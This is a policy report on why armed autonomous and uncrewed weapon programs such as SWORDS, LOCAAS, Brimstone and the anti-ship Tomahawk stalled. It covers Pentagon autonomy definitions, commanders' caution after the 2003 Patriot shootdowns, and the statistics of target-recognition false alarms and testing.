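# Why armed autonomous weapon programs stalled, and whether the same restraints would hold for more capable AI

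## What counts as an armed autonomous weapon, and which programs stalled

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without any further human decision. Some weapons already had parts of this ability in the Second World War. German submarines fired the Zaunkönig (Wren) torpedo, which ran straight for 400 meters and then steered toward the noise of a ship's propeller. Armies and navies now routinely use guns and missiles that shoot down incoming rockets faster than a crew could react. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such defenses.

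Weapons that search for something to attack have fared much worse. Since the 1980s the US military has paid for a string of them, along with gun-carrying robots and pilotless combat jets that left more of the work to people. It has repeatedly cancelled the program, removed the weapon or declined to use what it had bought. Britain and Russia have had similar disappointments. The reasons matter more now because the software in those machines was crude compared with current AI. Better software removes the obstacle if the machine could not tell a tank from a truck, but it may not change officers' minds if they objected to a machine choosing whom to kill.

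### Who selects the target

Much of the argument about these weapons relies on definitions from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a later version of the directive, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Israel's Harpy, which attacks enemy radars, meets this definition. It is a loitering munition, a missile or drone that flies over an area looking for a target and destroys itself in the attack. Whoever launches a Harpy knows the area and the kind of target, but not which radar it will hit.

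A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. One example is the AIM-120, an American air-to-air missile. A pilot sees an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile flies toward the aircraft, switches on its own radar seeker and homes in, and the pilot generally cannot call it back. Scharre, a former Pentagon official, likened such missiles to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect" (quoted in Lipton 2023). The AIM-120 still counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the aircraft and fired so that nothing else should be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

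An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets on its own while an operator watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships, works this way. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* explains that an operator can hand the shooting over to the algorithm when too many missiles are coming in for the crew to handle. The directive treats this as one kind of autonomous weapon. Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk of a human "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (supervised) or "out of the loop". Scharre and Horowitz, who use those terms, point out that an engagement may be over before the operator can react, so the operator can prevent only the next one.

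None of this depends on how intelligent the machine is. A landmine has a very simple trigger and operates without human control once laid (the directive excludes mines). A drone that could recognize hundreds of vehicle types would be semi-autonomous if a person chose each vehicle it attacked. AI can therefore become far more capable without any weapon becoming more autonomous, and the reverse is also possible.

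The definitions depend on what people intend. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, so the same hardware can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on orders and tactics. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Altius drones made by the defense company Anduril. They can find and track targets and carry out a whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack. Applying the definitions in the field can also be difficult. The directive counts a particular formation of tanks as a "specific target group", but not a model of tank. The article describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent after a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier and that has since scattered. The directive doesn't settle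 whether drones that chase the strays are still attacking what a human selected.

The wording has barely changed since 2012. The original used "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time; the 2023 text uses only "operator" but defines the operator as a person. Larger changes may follow. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a White House memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

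### Remote control

A person steers a remotely operated weapon from a distance and decides when it fires. The Predator and Reaper drones used in Afghanistan and Iraq were remotely operated, as were several of the machines that newspapers introduced as robot soldiers. *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (Holland Michel and Gettinger, 2016), a review from Bard College's drone research center, describes a US Army helicopter with a sniper rifle that an operator could aim with an Xbox controller, and SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a machine gun that soldiers controlled remotely. Other machines were autonomous in one task but not in another. The X-47B, a pilotless Navy jet, landed on an aircraft carrier by itself, but that doesn't show who would have chosen its targets.

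These weapons still belong in the record because some of the doubts that held them back, such as whether they would break down and who would be to blame if they hit the wrong people, apply more strongly to autonomous weapons. But a stalled remote-controlled gun cannot be evidence that anyone feared letting a machine choose targets, because the gun did not choose its own.

### Twelve programs that stalled

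In this report, a program has stalled if the military cancelled it, cut it back, removed its weapon, or took delivery but did not allow its use as designed. Work on the technology sometimes continued after a program stalled. The Army ended its MULE robot vehicle program in 2011, but the MULE evolved into another vehicle that soldiers went on testing.

| Program | Main years | Intended use | Degree of autonomy | Outcome |
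|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile (US) | 1980s–1990s | Search for and hit enemy ships | Autonomous | Served, then left the inventory |
| LOCAAS (US) | 1990s–2000s | Small loitering munition against tanks | Autonomous | Never deployed |
| SWORDS (US) | 2003–2009 | Tracked robot with a machine gun | Remote control | Three went to Iraq and stayed in fixed positions |
| J-UCAS (US) | 2003–2006 | Pilotless combat jet for the Air Force and Navy | Flew itself; people to approve strikes | Cancelled; the Navy kept a demonstrator |
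| Armed robots of Future Combat Systems (US) | 2003–2011 | Armed ground vehicles to fight beside Army units | Partly self-driving; soldiers to control fire | Cancelled |
| NLOS-LS (US) | 2004–2010 | Guided missiles fired from an unattended box | Semi-autonomous | Cancelled |
| UCLASS (US) | 2011–2016 | Carrier drone for surveillance and strike | Flew itself; people to approve strikes | Became a refueling aircraft |
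| Fire Shadow (UK) | 2000s–2010s | Loitering munition for the artillery | Semi-autonomous | Delivered, never used in combat |
| Golden Horde (US) | 2019–2021 | Bombs that share data and divide up targets in flight | Near the border of autonomous | Tested, not bought |
| Uran-9 (Russia) | 2010s | Small robot tank | Remote control | Poor results in trials in Syria |
| Robotic Combat Vehicle (US) | 2010s–2025 | Armed scout vehicle without a crew | Remote control, partly self-driving | Cancelled |
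| Replicator (US) | 2023–2025 | Thousands of cheap drones within two years | Mixed | Hundreds arrived by the deadline |

Two rows are not clear cases of stalled programs. The US Navy had the Tomahawk anti-ship missile in its inventory for years before giving it up. The Uran-9 was more a disappointment than a cancellation. A Russian military researcher reported in 2018 that operators in Syria could control it from only 300 to 500 meters away among low buildings, against an intended range of several kilometers.

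As the autonomy column shows, only the Tomahawk anti-ship missile and LOCAAS plainly meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. Golden Horde comes close, and Replicator was a purchasing drive covering many kinds of machine. In the other eight programs, a person was to go on choosing the targets, and they stalled anyway. So only two or three cases can support the claim that militaries are reluctant to let machines kill. The rest show how hard it has been to field armed uncrewed machines at all.

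### What the Bard review counted

A list of failures cannot show how common failure is, so the Bard review is more useful on that question. Its undergraduate researchers looked up what had become of systems that the defense analyst Peter W. Singer had presented in *Wired for War* (2009) as early signs of a revolution in robotics. Of 30 systems, 13 were active or deployed in 2016, three were still in development, and 14 were cancelled or inactive.

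Only about six of the systems that had ended ever carried a weapon or had an armed version: the sniper helicopter, SWORDS, the MULE, the X-47, a test vehicle called Crusher, and the Hunter drone, which the Army fitted with bombs in Iraq. Crusher finished on schedule and the Hunter retired after nearly 20 years of service, so the 14 should not be read as the share of robots that the military rejected. The unarmed systems included a four-legged pack robot that the Marines found too loud, an airship that crashed in a Pennsylvania forest, and a Stanford robot that climbed walls.

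Some programs survived, including C-RAM, a land-based system derived from the Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar shells without waiting for a person to act. By early 2016 it had made more than 300 intercepts. It was the clearest case in the review of a weapon that fired on its own, but its targets were incoming shells rather than people, and the Army deployed it and kept paying for upgrades. Autonomy alone was not enough to stop C-RAM.

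### Rules, side effects and inability

A restraint is anything inside or around a military that slows or stops the fielding of a weapon, whether or not anyone meant it to. The restraints in this history have quite different origins.

Some restraints are rules that people wrote for that purpose. Directive 3000.09 requires senior review, an extra approval by top Pentagon officials, for certain autonomous weapons. Other examples are rules of engagement, the orders on when and how a force may fire, and the terms on which a company will sell its software.

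Other restraints are side effects of how institutions work. An air force run by pilots may prefer aircraft with pilots in them. A weapon without a sponsor loses funding when budgets shrink, and a program that shares a budget line with a troubled one can be cancelled along with it. These decisions can restrain autonomous weapons even when the people making them have no view on autonomy.

Programs also stall because the technology doesn't work well enough. The sensor cannot identify the target, the radio link drops, or the robot breaks down. Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan to rebuild its ground forces around networked and robotic vehicles, had serious problems of this kind. When the Army declared in 2003 that the program had passed a major milestone, some people thought part of the technology needed another decade.

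The difference matters because each kind of restraint ends differently. A rule lasts until someone with authority changes or waives it, and the directive allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. That makes a rule fragile in wartime, though a named official has to make the decision. Side effects end without such a decision. They last only while an institution's interests happen to run against the weapon, and if those interests change, the same institution may push for it just as hard. Inability is the least dependable restraint when technology is improving, since it can disappear without anyone deciding anything.

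In practice, these kinds of restraint overlap. The directive requires realistic testing against an adversary who adapts, so a weapon that cannot pass is held back by both a technical limit and a rule. Just Security observes that policies on human control often derive from technical limits. If so, progress in AI could weaken some of the rules along with the limits, because the officials who wrote those rules would lose their best reason for keeping them. But a rule could also outlast the problem that prompted it, as many military rules do.

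### Why the official reason is not enough

The reason a military gives for ending a program is often true but incomplete. "Budget priorities" applies to nearly every cancellation, but it doesn't explain why a particular weapon ranked so low. A single decision can also end many projects at once. Future Combat Systems comprised 18 technologies, so its end in 2009 is poor evidence of what the Army thought of the few that carried guns.

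Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether the directive has stopped many weapons or none. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined by email to comment on the review of any particular weapon. If senior review had ended a program, the public might never learn of it. Nor would outsiders hear of an idea that engineers dropped early because they expected the review to go badly.

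The best evidence that a restraint caused a program to stall is a document or testimony from the time in which the decision-makers name the restraint as their reason. Without that, the weapon should have worked and been funded, since otherwise technical failure or lack of money would be enough to explain the stall. It also helps if a human-controlled version went ahead while the autonomous version stopped, if another country with the same technology but without the restraint fielded the weapon, or if work resumed soon after a rule changed. A general's speech about keeping humans in charge, made years after the cancellation, is very weak evidence.

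Few of the twelve programs come near that standard. SWORDS comes closer than most because the Army had already overcome the usual obstacles. It had built and armed the robots and shipped three to Iraq, where they only guarded bases from fixed positions. Even for SWORDS, the evidence is mixed. Holland Michel and Gettinger cite an Army colonel from the program who spoke of reliability problems and also said that "nobody had the remotest idea of how to employ a ground robot".

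## Commanders who would not release the weapon

SWORDS, the Army's remote-controlled robot with a machine gun, stalled at the last step before combat, when officers declined to send it out.

The commander whose troops would use a new weapon makes the last decision about it. Developers certify that it is safe enough to ship, and the commander, who has usually seen little of the testing, decides where and when troops may fire it. If it kills the wrong people, investigators will ask who authorized its use, but they won't ask how many soldiers an unused weapon might have saved. Because the weapon's benefit is uncertain and the troops already have another way to do the job, the commander gives up little by restricting it. The restriction also tends to last, because a weapon that is never deployed builds no record of working safely, and the next commander has no better grounds for trusting it.

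### SWORDS behind sandbags

The SWORDS robots were Talon bomb-disposal robots with a gun mount bolted on. In January 2005, the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* reported that the Army was preparing to send 18 of them to Iraq that spring, but none went until more than two years later. According to a 2008 history of the program in the online magazine Strange Horizons, one likely reason was that transmission problems sometimes made the robot ignore commands or obey them as much as eight seconds late. Before deployment, the engineers made it disregard any command that did not arrive at once and added switches to shut it down.

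The three robots sent to Iraq in the summer of 2007 were stuck behind sandbags, according to Magnuson's 2008 report in the trade magazine National Defense, *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*. Robert Quinn, a vice president at the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, said senior Army leaders were uncomfortable about the safety of sending them on combat missions. If the robot could not move, Quinn asked, "why not just put it on a tripod"? He also described a circular problem in which the Army had no tactics for armed ground robots and could not develop any until it had enough robots to train with.

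Kevin Fahey, the Army's program executive for ground combat systems, said the SWORDS turret had moved without a command. The gun had never fired by itself, he said, but "everybody lost confidence in it". He also said the Army had developed the robot in a hurry, without thorough engineering, and that one serious accident might keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years.

Accounts of the fault differ. Foster-Miller acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before a safety certification in 2006. It blamed a loose wire, a broken solder joint and an overheated motor that shut off and let the robot slide down a slope. Years later Magnuson, in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, repeated a different story, that one robot's chassis moved by itself at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before deployment. The commander in Iraq then ordered troops to use the machines as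 fixed gun posts. If that story is right, the previous year's certificate would not have reassured officers who had just seen the robot move by itself.

### The rumor of a robot mutiny

A more dramatic version of these events still circulates. On April 9, 2008, Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had pulled SWORDS off the battlefield almost immediately. Fahey had told a robotics conference that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move", which the magazine's writer took to mean that the robot had swung around in the wrong direction. Two days later, The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) described the robot as apparently trying to aim at American soldiers. Gizmodo's *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters in Iraq* also described it as pointing at friendly troops. In the remarks Popular Mechanics quoted, Fahey had not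 said that the gun pointed at anyone.

A correction came quickly in Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), which reprinted the original passage beside an email in which Fahey wrote that the robots were still deployed. Foster-Miller's spokesperson called the whole story "an urban legend", a denial that Gizmodo also published in *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq*. Danger Room then added Magnuson's reporting that the robots were in Iraq but could not patrol. By April 16, Popular Mechanics was complaining that others had used its article to start "a false online rumor", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor* (2008). The magazine also noted that nobody had explained the "technical issues" the Army admitted to.

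Foster-Miller's denials also need some caution, since the company was developing a successor to sell. It insisted that SWORDS had not lost funding, but the Army's project office said the robot was not currently funded. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a Naval War College paper by an Army lieutenant colonel, includes the office's statement. The office also said that the 3rd Infantry Division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty, and that they had not fired in combat. Shay still made a milder form of the same mistake by writing that someone had halted the test.

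In the better-supported version, nothing went wrong in Iraq, and officers restricted the robot because it had shown faults during development and they thought an accident might follow. This supports a different conclusion from the false version, in which a robot nearly shot soldiers and the Army became afraid.

### MAARS, the successor

Foster-Miller's next armed robot was MAARS, the Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System. It carried a heavier machine gun and four grenade launchers, and the company advertised it as safer and easier to control. Strange Horizons reported that the first one left for testing in Iraq in June 2008, but more than two years later Shay still referred to a combat trial as a future event. In 2010 MAARS performed for large crowds at Fort Benning in Georgia, advancing through a mock village and laying down covering fire as intended. A Marine Corps laboratory had paid for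 the work.

That success did not lead to a program of record, meaning a program with its own line in the long-term defense budget. When Magnuson looked back almost a decade after SWORDS reached Iraq, neither the Army nor the Marines had such a program for any armed ground robot, and the US military had no armed ground robots in its inventory. MAARS is weaker evidence about commanders than SWORDS because there is no account of a named officer refusing it, and it may simply have lacked a buyer.

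### Patriot and the shootdowns of 2003

Caution over the Patriot air defense system, which the Army fielded in 1984, came after people had died. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize each shot. In automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a defense against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. Patriot crews were first instructed not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles move too fast for manual control, so crews turned it on against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to trust it.

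*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The share against friendly aircraft, 18 percent, makes the system look very poor at identification because it leaves out the aircraft that Patriot correctly ignored. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually.

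On March 23 a battery guarding an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed the two men aboard, Kevin Main and David Williams. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had less than 10 seconds to decide, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defense. The Army had taught them to trust the system.

Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. About a week and a half later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The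 interceptor's own seeker locked onto a Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan White. Commanders had wanted a second look before each shot, but the standby order ensured that only if the director remembered, under pressure, that a launcher switched to ready could fire automatically.

After this the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so the order all but removed Patriot from the war. Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the order did no harm, but it might have done a great deal two weeks earlier. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none of them caused damage or deaths.

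An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had followed their training. After 1991 the Army had shortened that training and put less experienced people at the controls, though Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not hold the crews responsible either, according to a December 2004 Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database. An officer deciding whether to release an automated weapon could reasonably conclude from this case that whoever gives the last order may be blamed, even for faults that began years earlier.

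The Army revised the software, added oversight to the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result), trained crews on situations like those of 2003, and taught them to question the system's classifications. These reforms only partly worked. In a 2006 test of the new software, crews still made similar mistakes, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, found in fiscal 2013 that training remained inadequate for complex engagements. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the training was not much longer than before, and that the Air Force still held the authority to fire. Restricting the weapon took only an order, but retraining the crews required time, money and a different way of assigning soldiers.

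Ding (2024) traces the problem even further back, to how the military buys software. Before an earlier Patriot accident, specialists knew that the computer lost precision when it ran for a long time, and they had written a fix. They did not rush it to the field because they doubted that crews would leave the computer running that long. Ding cites the 2003 shootdowns as another case of this disconnect between contractors and users. On this view, a commander's refusal is a late and crude substitute for a conversation that contractors and users should have had during development. SWORDS, which Fahey said skipped thorough engineering, fits that view fairly well.

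### Brimstone and the rules of engagement

Commanders can also restrict one mode of a weapon and still use the others. Britain designed the Brimstone missile for a war against columns of Soviet tanks. A jet's crew could fire it toward an area, where its radar would search for a vehicle to hit. In that mode it would count as an autonomous weapon, like the Harpy. By the time it entered service in 2005, British aircraft were fighting insurgents who lived among civilians.

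The Brimstone missile's radar could not tell a pickup truck full of insurgents from a school bus, according to Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*. The rules of engagement required a person to watch the target until the moment of impact, which ruled out a missile that found its own target. The Royal Air Force urgently requested a second seeker that would follow a laser beam, so that a person could point out the target. When the head of the RAF confirmed the upgrade in June 2008, FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the missile's fire-and-forget design had "posed a challenge to military planners" since its introduction. The RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* dates its first operational use to 2009, so the missile apparently went about four years without being fired in combat.

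Britain still used the radar mode in Libya in 2011, when Tornados found a large group of the regime's armored vehicles near Sebha and fired about two dozen Brimstones at once, each guided by radar to a separate target. It was the first such salvo in combat, and seven or eight vehicles were seen burning. Later, over Iraq and Syria, the rules again required crews to identify each target by eye, and UST Media reports that this kept the missile's limited autonomy out of use. Britain then apparently supplied the original version to Ukraine. Justin Bronk of the think tank RUSI, in the institute's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, describes a missile that can find and kill vehicles inside an area its operators assign.

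Brimstone is the best evidence in this section that caution depended on circumstances. Its radar mode was off limits where a mistake would probably have killed civilians, but available against tanks in open country. Ordinary rules of engagement were enough to set these limits, without a special policy on autonomy. Directive 3000.09, which aims to prevent unintended engagements, came later and does not bind the British.

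### Judgments about risk, or dislike of new machines?

Conservatism among officers does not seem to explain what happened to SWORDS, because the same Army was adopting robots quickly. The number of ground robots in Iraq rose from 150 at the end of 2004 to about 12,000 at the end of 2008, according to Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War*. Soldiers did not always object to arming them, either. Fortune (2016) reports that troops in Iraq strapped land mines to MARCbots, small remote-controlled robots not designed as weapons, to use against insurgents.

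The military has also tolerated serious accidents in machines it badly wanted. Strange Horizons points to the V-22 Osprey, whose program continued although 30 people died in testing, and to an early Predator drone that nearly crashed into a school in the Balkans. So commanders seem to have kept SWORDS behind sandbags because the robot could do little for them, not just because it had a fault. Another National Defense item, *Gun-toting robots*, suggested that a child with a baseball bat could defeat it. When a weapon offers so little, a small doubt about safety is enough to keep it idle, and three robots could never have run long enough to remove that doubt statistically.

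Money was a separate problem. The Army had approved 80 more SWORDS, and in *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007), a Military.com article, an Army spokesman blamed limited funding for the delay. The shortage began before Fahey's remarks, so it was not simply a result of lost confidence. It may explain why the 80 never arrived, but it cannot explain why the three robots already bought, armed and in Iraq stayed in one place.

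The evidence that commanders feared personal blame is thinner. The commander in Iraq gave no public reason for the order, and Quinn, who reported the leadership's unease, worked for the manufacturer. Fahey's stated worry was about the future of armed robots, not anyone's career. The sources support the view that commanders judged the robot not safe or useful enough to risk an accident. It is plausible that officers were also protecting themselves, especially after the Patriot reprimand, but this is an inference.

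### Who is safer when the weapon stays idle

Supporters of armed robots thought the caution left soldiers exposed. Gunshots were the second most common cause of battlefield casualties in Iraq, after improvised bombs, and a robot could go around a corner or into a building first. Joe Dyer of the robot maker iRobot said, "A robot can shoot second." A soldier under fire may have to shoot before knowing who is there, but one steering a robot can wait, which might protect civilians too.

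Shay argued the opposite. City walls block radio signals, so the operator had to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot, often in danger, and watch two places at once. The robot's camera showed less than a human eye would see. Both problems made it harder to tell fighters from civilians. Shay also thought that driving a robot into a family's home and opening fire would turn the population against the troops. Shay considered it unethical to risk civilians to save soldiers, believing that soldiers have a duty to accept some risk for the people they protect.

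SWORDS never went on patrol, so nobody knows whether its operators would have made fewer mistakes because they were calmer or more because they saw less. Shay had the stronger case about the robots of 2010, which had narrow cameras and short radio range. Better sensors and radios weaken that case, but they don't weaken the argument about soldiers sharing the danger.

Brimstone's delay probably protected civilians, and it ended with a version that crews could use near civilians. The RAF fired more than 120 Brimstones in Libya, with a reported success rate of 98 percent. The Patriot order was meant to protect aircraft, but it would have put troops on the ground at risk if Iraq had fired a few more missiles.

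This restraint depended on an officer who could forbid the weapon's use, expected more blame for an accident than for losses the weapon might have prevented, and had another acceptable way to do the job.

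## Technical limits: finding the right target and proving it

The officers who kept SWORDS behind sandbags were judging a risk that nobody had measured. Measuring the risk of a weapon that picks its own targets means finding out how often its software would attack the wrong thing. Both the arithmetic and the sensors make that difficult.

### Homing and searching

Most guided weapons, like the AIM-120, home in on a target a person has already chosen, so the seeker, the sensor in the weapon's nose, has little to sort out. A laser-guided bomb leaves even less to the machine. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, a study for the think tank CSBA, notes that the operator can switch off the guidance laser during the bomb's fall, which typically lasts less than 30 seconds.

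The software in a weapon that searches an area must find every object that might be a target, classify each one and reject those that aren't. Rejection is the hard part, because a stretch of countryside holds far more trucks, tractors, sheds and wrecks than tanks. Israel's Harpy avoids much of this difficulty because it looks for radars, which emit signals that few other objects do. A missile launcher parked under trees is much harder to find and identify.

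Engineers can set the software to attack only objects that closely match its target, but it then misses more real targets, especially partly hidden ones. Researchers at first had no agreed way to measure this tradeoff, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on radar images. They later began reporting the probability of detecting a real target together with the probability of a false alarm. The detection probability means little alone, because software that labeled every object a tank would detect every tank.

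### How mistakes grow with the area

For a weapon that searches for targets, the more useful figure is the number of false targets per square kilometer. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024), which tested software that looks for unexploded bombs on runways, measured false alarms by area. One false alarm on the test's 4,270-square-meter stretch of runway is equivalent to more than 230 per square kilometer. A repair crew can check one suspicious object, but a weapon that searched 50 square kilometers at that rate would encounter more than 11,000. Bombs on a runway are much smaller than tanks, so this calculation doesn't predict how weapons would perform, but it shows that a false-alarm rate that is tolerable over a small area can be unusable over a large one.

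Suppose a far better weapon attacked the wrong object only 0.01 times per square kilometer, or once in every 100 square kilometers (an invented rate). If it searches 50 square kilometers, the expected number of false attacks is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. If the misleading objects are scattered at random, the chance of meeting none of them is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent, so the chance of at least one false attack is about 39 percent.

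A loitering munition destroys itself in its first attack, so it also matters whether it finds a real target before a false one. If the area contains exactly one real target, in a random place, and the software always recognizes it, the weapon hits that target about 79 percent of the time and something else about 21 percent. If the area contains no real target, the chance of a false attack goes back up to 39 percent, so the weapon is most dangerous to bystanders when the intelligence behind the launch was wrong.

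The error rate is invented, but the area of 50 square kilometers was the official goal for each LOCAAS munition, according to a list of program goals that the Federation of American Scientists has kept online. A fighter was to carry 16 of the munitions. If it launched all 16 over separate areas with no enemy in them, about six would hit the wrong thing at that error rate.

Commanders can reduce the risk without better software by shrinking the search area. At the same error rate, a search of 5 square kilometers gives a 5 percent chance of a false attack. The RAF's Brimstone salvo near Sebha worked this way, since the crews had already found the armored vehicles. But this requires knowing roughly where the enemy is, and searching weapons are meant for attacks when nobody knows that.

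### What a clean test record proves

A low error rate is also hard to demonstrate. If a weapon fails at a rate p, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700.

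No military tests missiles on that scale. At the goal price of $33,000 each, 3,000 LOCAAS would have cost $99 million and used up a quarter of the planned purchase of 12,000. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 1998 solicitation, *Powered Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (P-LOCAAS)*, called for three successful guided flights. The 3/n rule doesn't work for so few trials, but the exact calculation shows that three flights without a failure can't rule out a failure rate as high as 63 percent.

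AFRL also required the contractor to test the seeker on towers and carry it under aircraft over ranges in Florida, Michigan and Nevada, against partly hidden targets and countermeasures, and then run it in a simulator. The government could hold back half of the test data, which made it harder for the contractor to tune the software to the test. Carrying a seeker under an aircraft is much cheaper than launching missiles and produces much more evidence about recognition. But by the same formula, the seeker would still have to search about 300 square kilometers without a mistake to show fewer than 0.01 false attacks per square kilometer, and the result would hold only for that kind of terrain.

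The formula assumes that every trial involves the same weapon in the same conditions. If engineers change the software, the old trials tested a different weapon. Engineers can argue that most of the evidence still applies after a small change, but that argument is weaker for software that learns from examples, because retraining it to recognize one vehicle can change how it classifies others.

New surroundings cause a similar problem. Researchers have long tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) warns that software can score well on MSTAR even when the vehicle is missing from the picture, because the background closely matches the one in its reference images. Most studies also left out the collection's decoy, so they didn't test whether the software could reject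 an object that only resembled a target. In combat, the software would face new backgrounds and many decoys.

The Air Force has long known about this. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Werner Dahm, then its chief scientist, told a conference that the service could gain enormously from highly autonomous systems, but that making sure they worked properly was a looming challenge. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002), a paper from the Air Force Institute of Technology, described promising progress on the individual technologies but insufficient tools for judging such munitions, which existed mostly on paper.

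### The Tomahawk that hunted ships

The US Navy faced the search problem at sea. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the Navy in the early 1970s, pushed for a long-range missile that ships and submarines could fire at enemy ships. The anti-ship Tomahawk entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. It navigated by tracking its own movements, then used a radar seeker to find a ship. Its range was 460 kilometers, according to CSIS's *Tomahawk*.

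The missile had a short life for two reasons, according to a U.S. Naval Institute history. The fleet could not identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and the missile was slow enough that a fast ship could move a long way before it arrived. At the speeds the history lists for a later Tomahawk, 375 to 560 miles per hour, a shot at full range would take 30 to 45 minutes. By then, a warship doing 30 knots could be about 28 to 42 kilometers from its starting point in any direction, within a circle of roughly 2,500 square kilometers or more. That is about 50 times the area of a LOCAAS search, and it might contain merchant ships.

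The land-attack Tomahawk had much the same body and engine but did not have this problem, because its targets were fixed. American ships and submarines launched 297 of them in the 1991 Gulf War, 282 of which made the transition to flight, and the United States kept using them for decades. This is good evidence that the difficulty of finding a target held back the anti-ship version, since the rest of the missile plainly worked. The collapse of the Soviet Union was probably also a factor, because its fleet had been the obvious target and the Navy took the anti-ship missiles off its warships in 1994, after the collapse.

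In 2016 the Navy requested $434 million to start modifying 245 land-attack Tomahawks so that they could also hit ships. By then the newest model had a two-way satellite link that let its crew send it a new target in flight. Better outside information can therefore make up for a seeker that cannot search well alone, as long as the link keeps working.

### LOCAAS and the added data link

LOCAAS was meant to find targets like the mobile Scud launchers Iraq used in the same war, which came out of hiding only long enough to fire. Coalition aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 100 of them, but researchers could not later confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. A cheap missile that could search for the launchers by itself seemed a promising answer.

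The early results were good. The first version had no engine and flew three times. On the last flight, FlightGlobal's Warwick reported, it picked out a Scud launcher from an array of tank targets, and Lockheed Martin said it would have scored a direct hit. But choosing among military vehicles, as in this test, is easier than rejecting farm machinery over 50 square kilometers, and the program's engineers knew that. The Federation of American Scientists' *LOCAAS Evolution Continued*, an official slide on the powered version that followed, lists advanced algorithms as a requirement for limiting false alarms in a wide-area search.

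In 2007 Watts wrote that target recognition, which people had expected to be the hardest part, appeared to have been "surprisingly successful". Yet all the signs were that the Air Force would let the LOCAAS missile program lapse. Watts blamed senior officers' reluctance to accept a truly autonomous weapon more than he blamed technology or cost. The main evidence was that the Air Force had insisted on adding a data link so a person could stop the missile, although the program's whole purpose was to show that the missile could work alone. The link also gave the enemy a signal to jam, which a fully autonomous missile would not have done.

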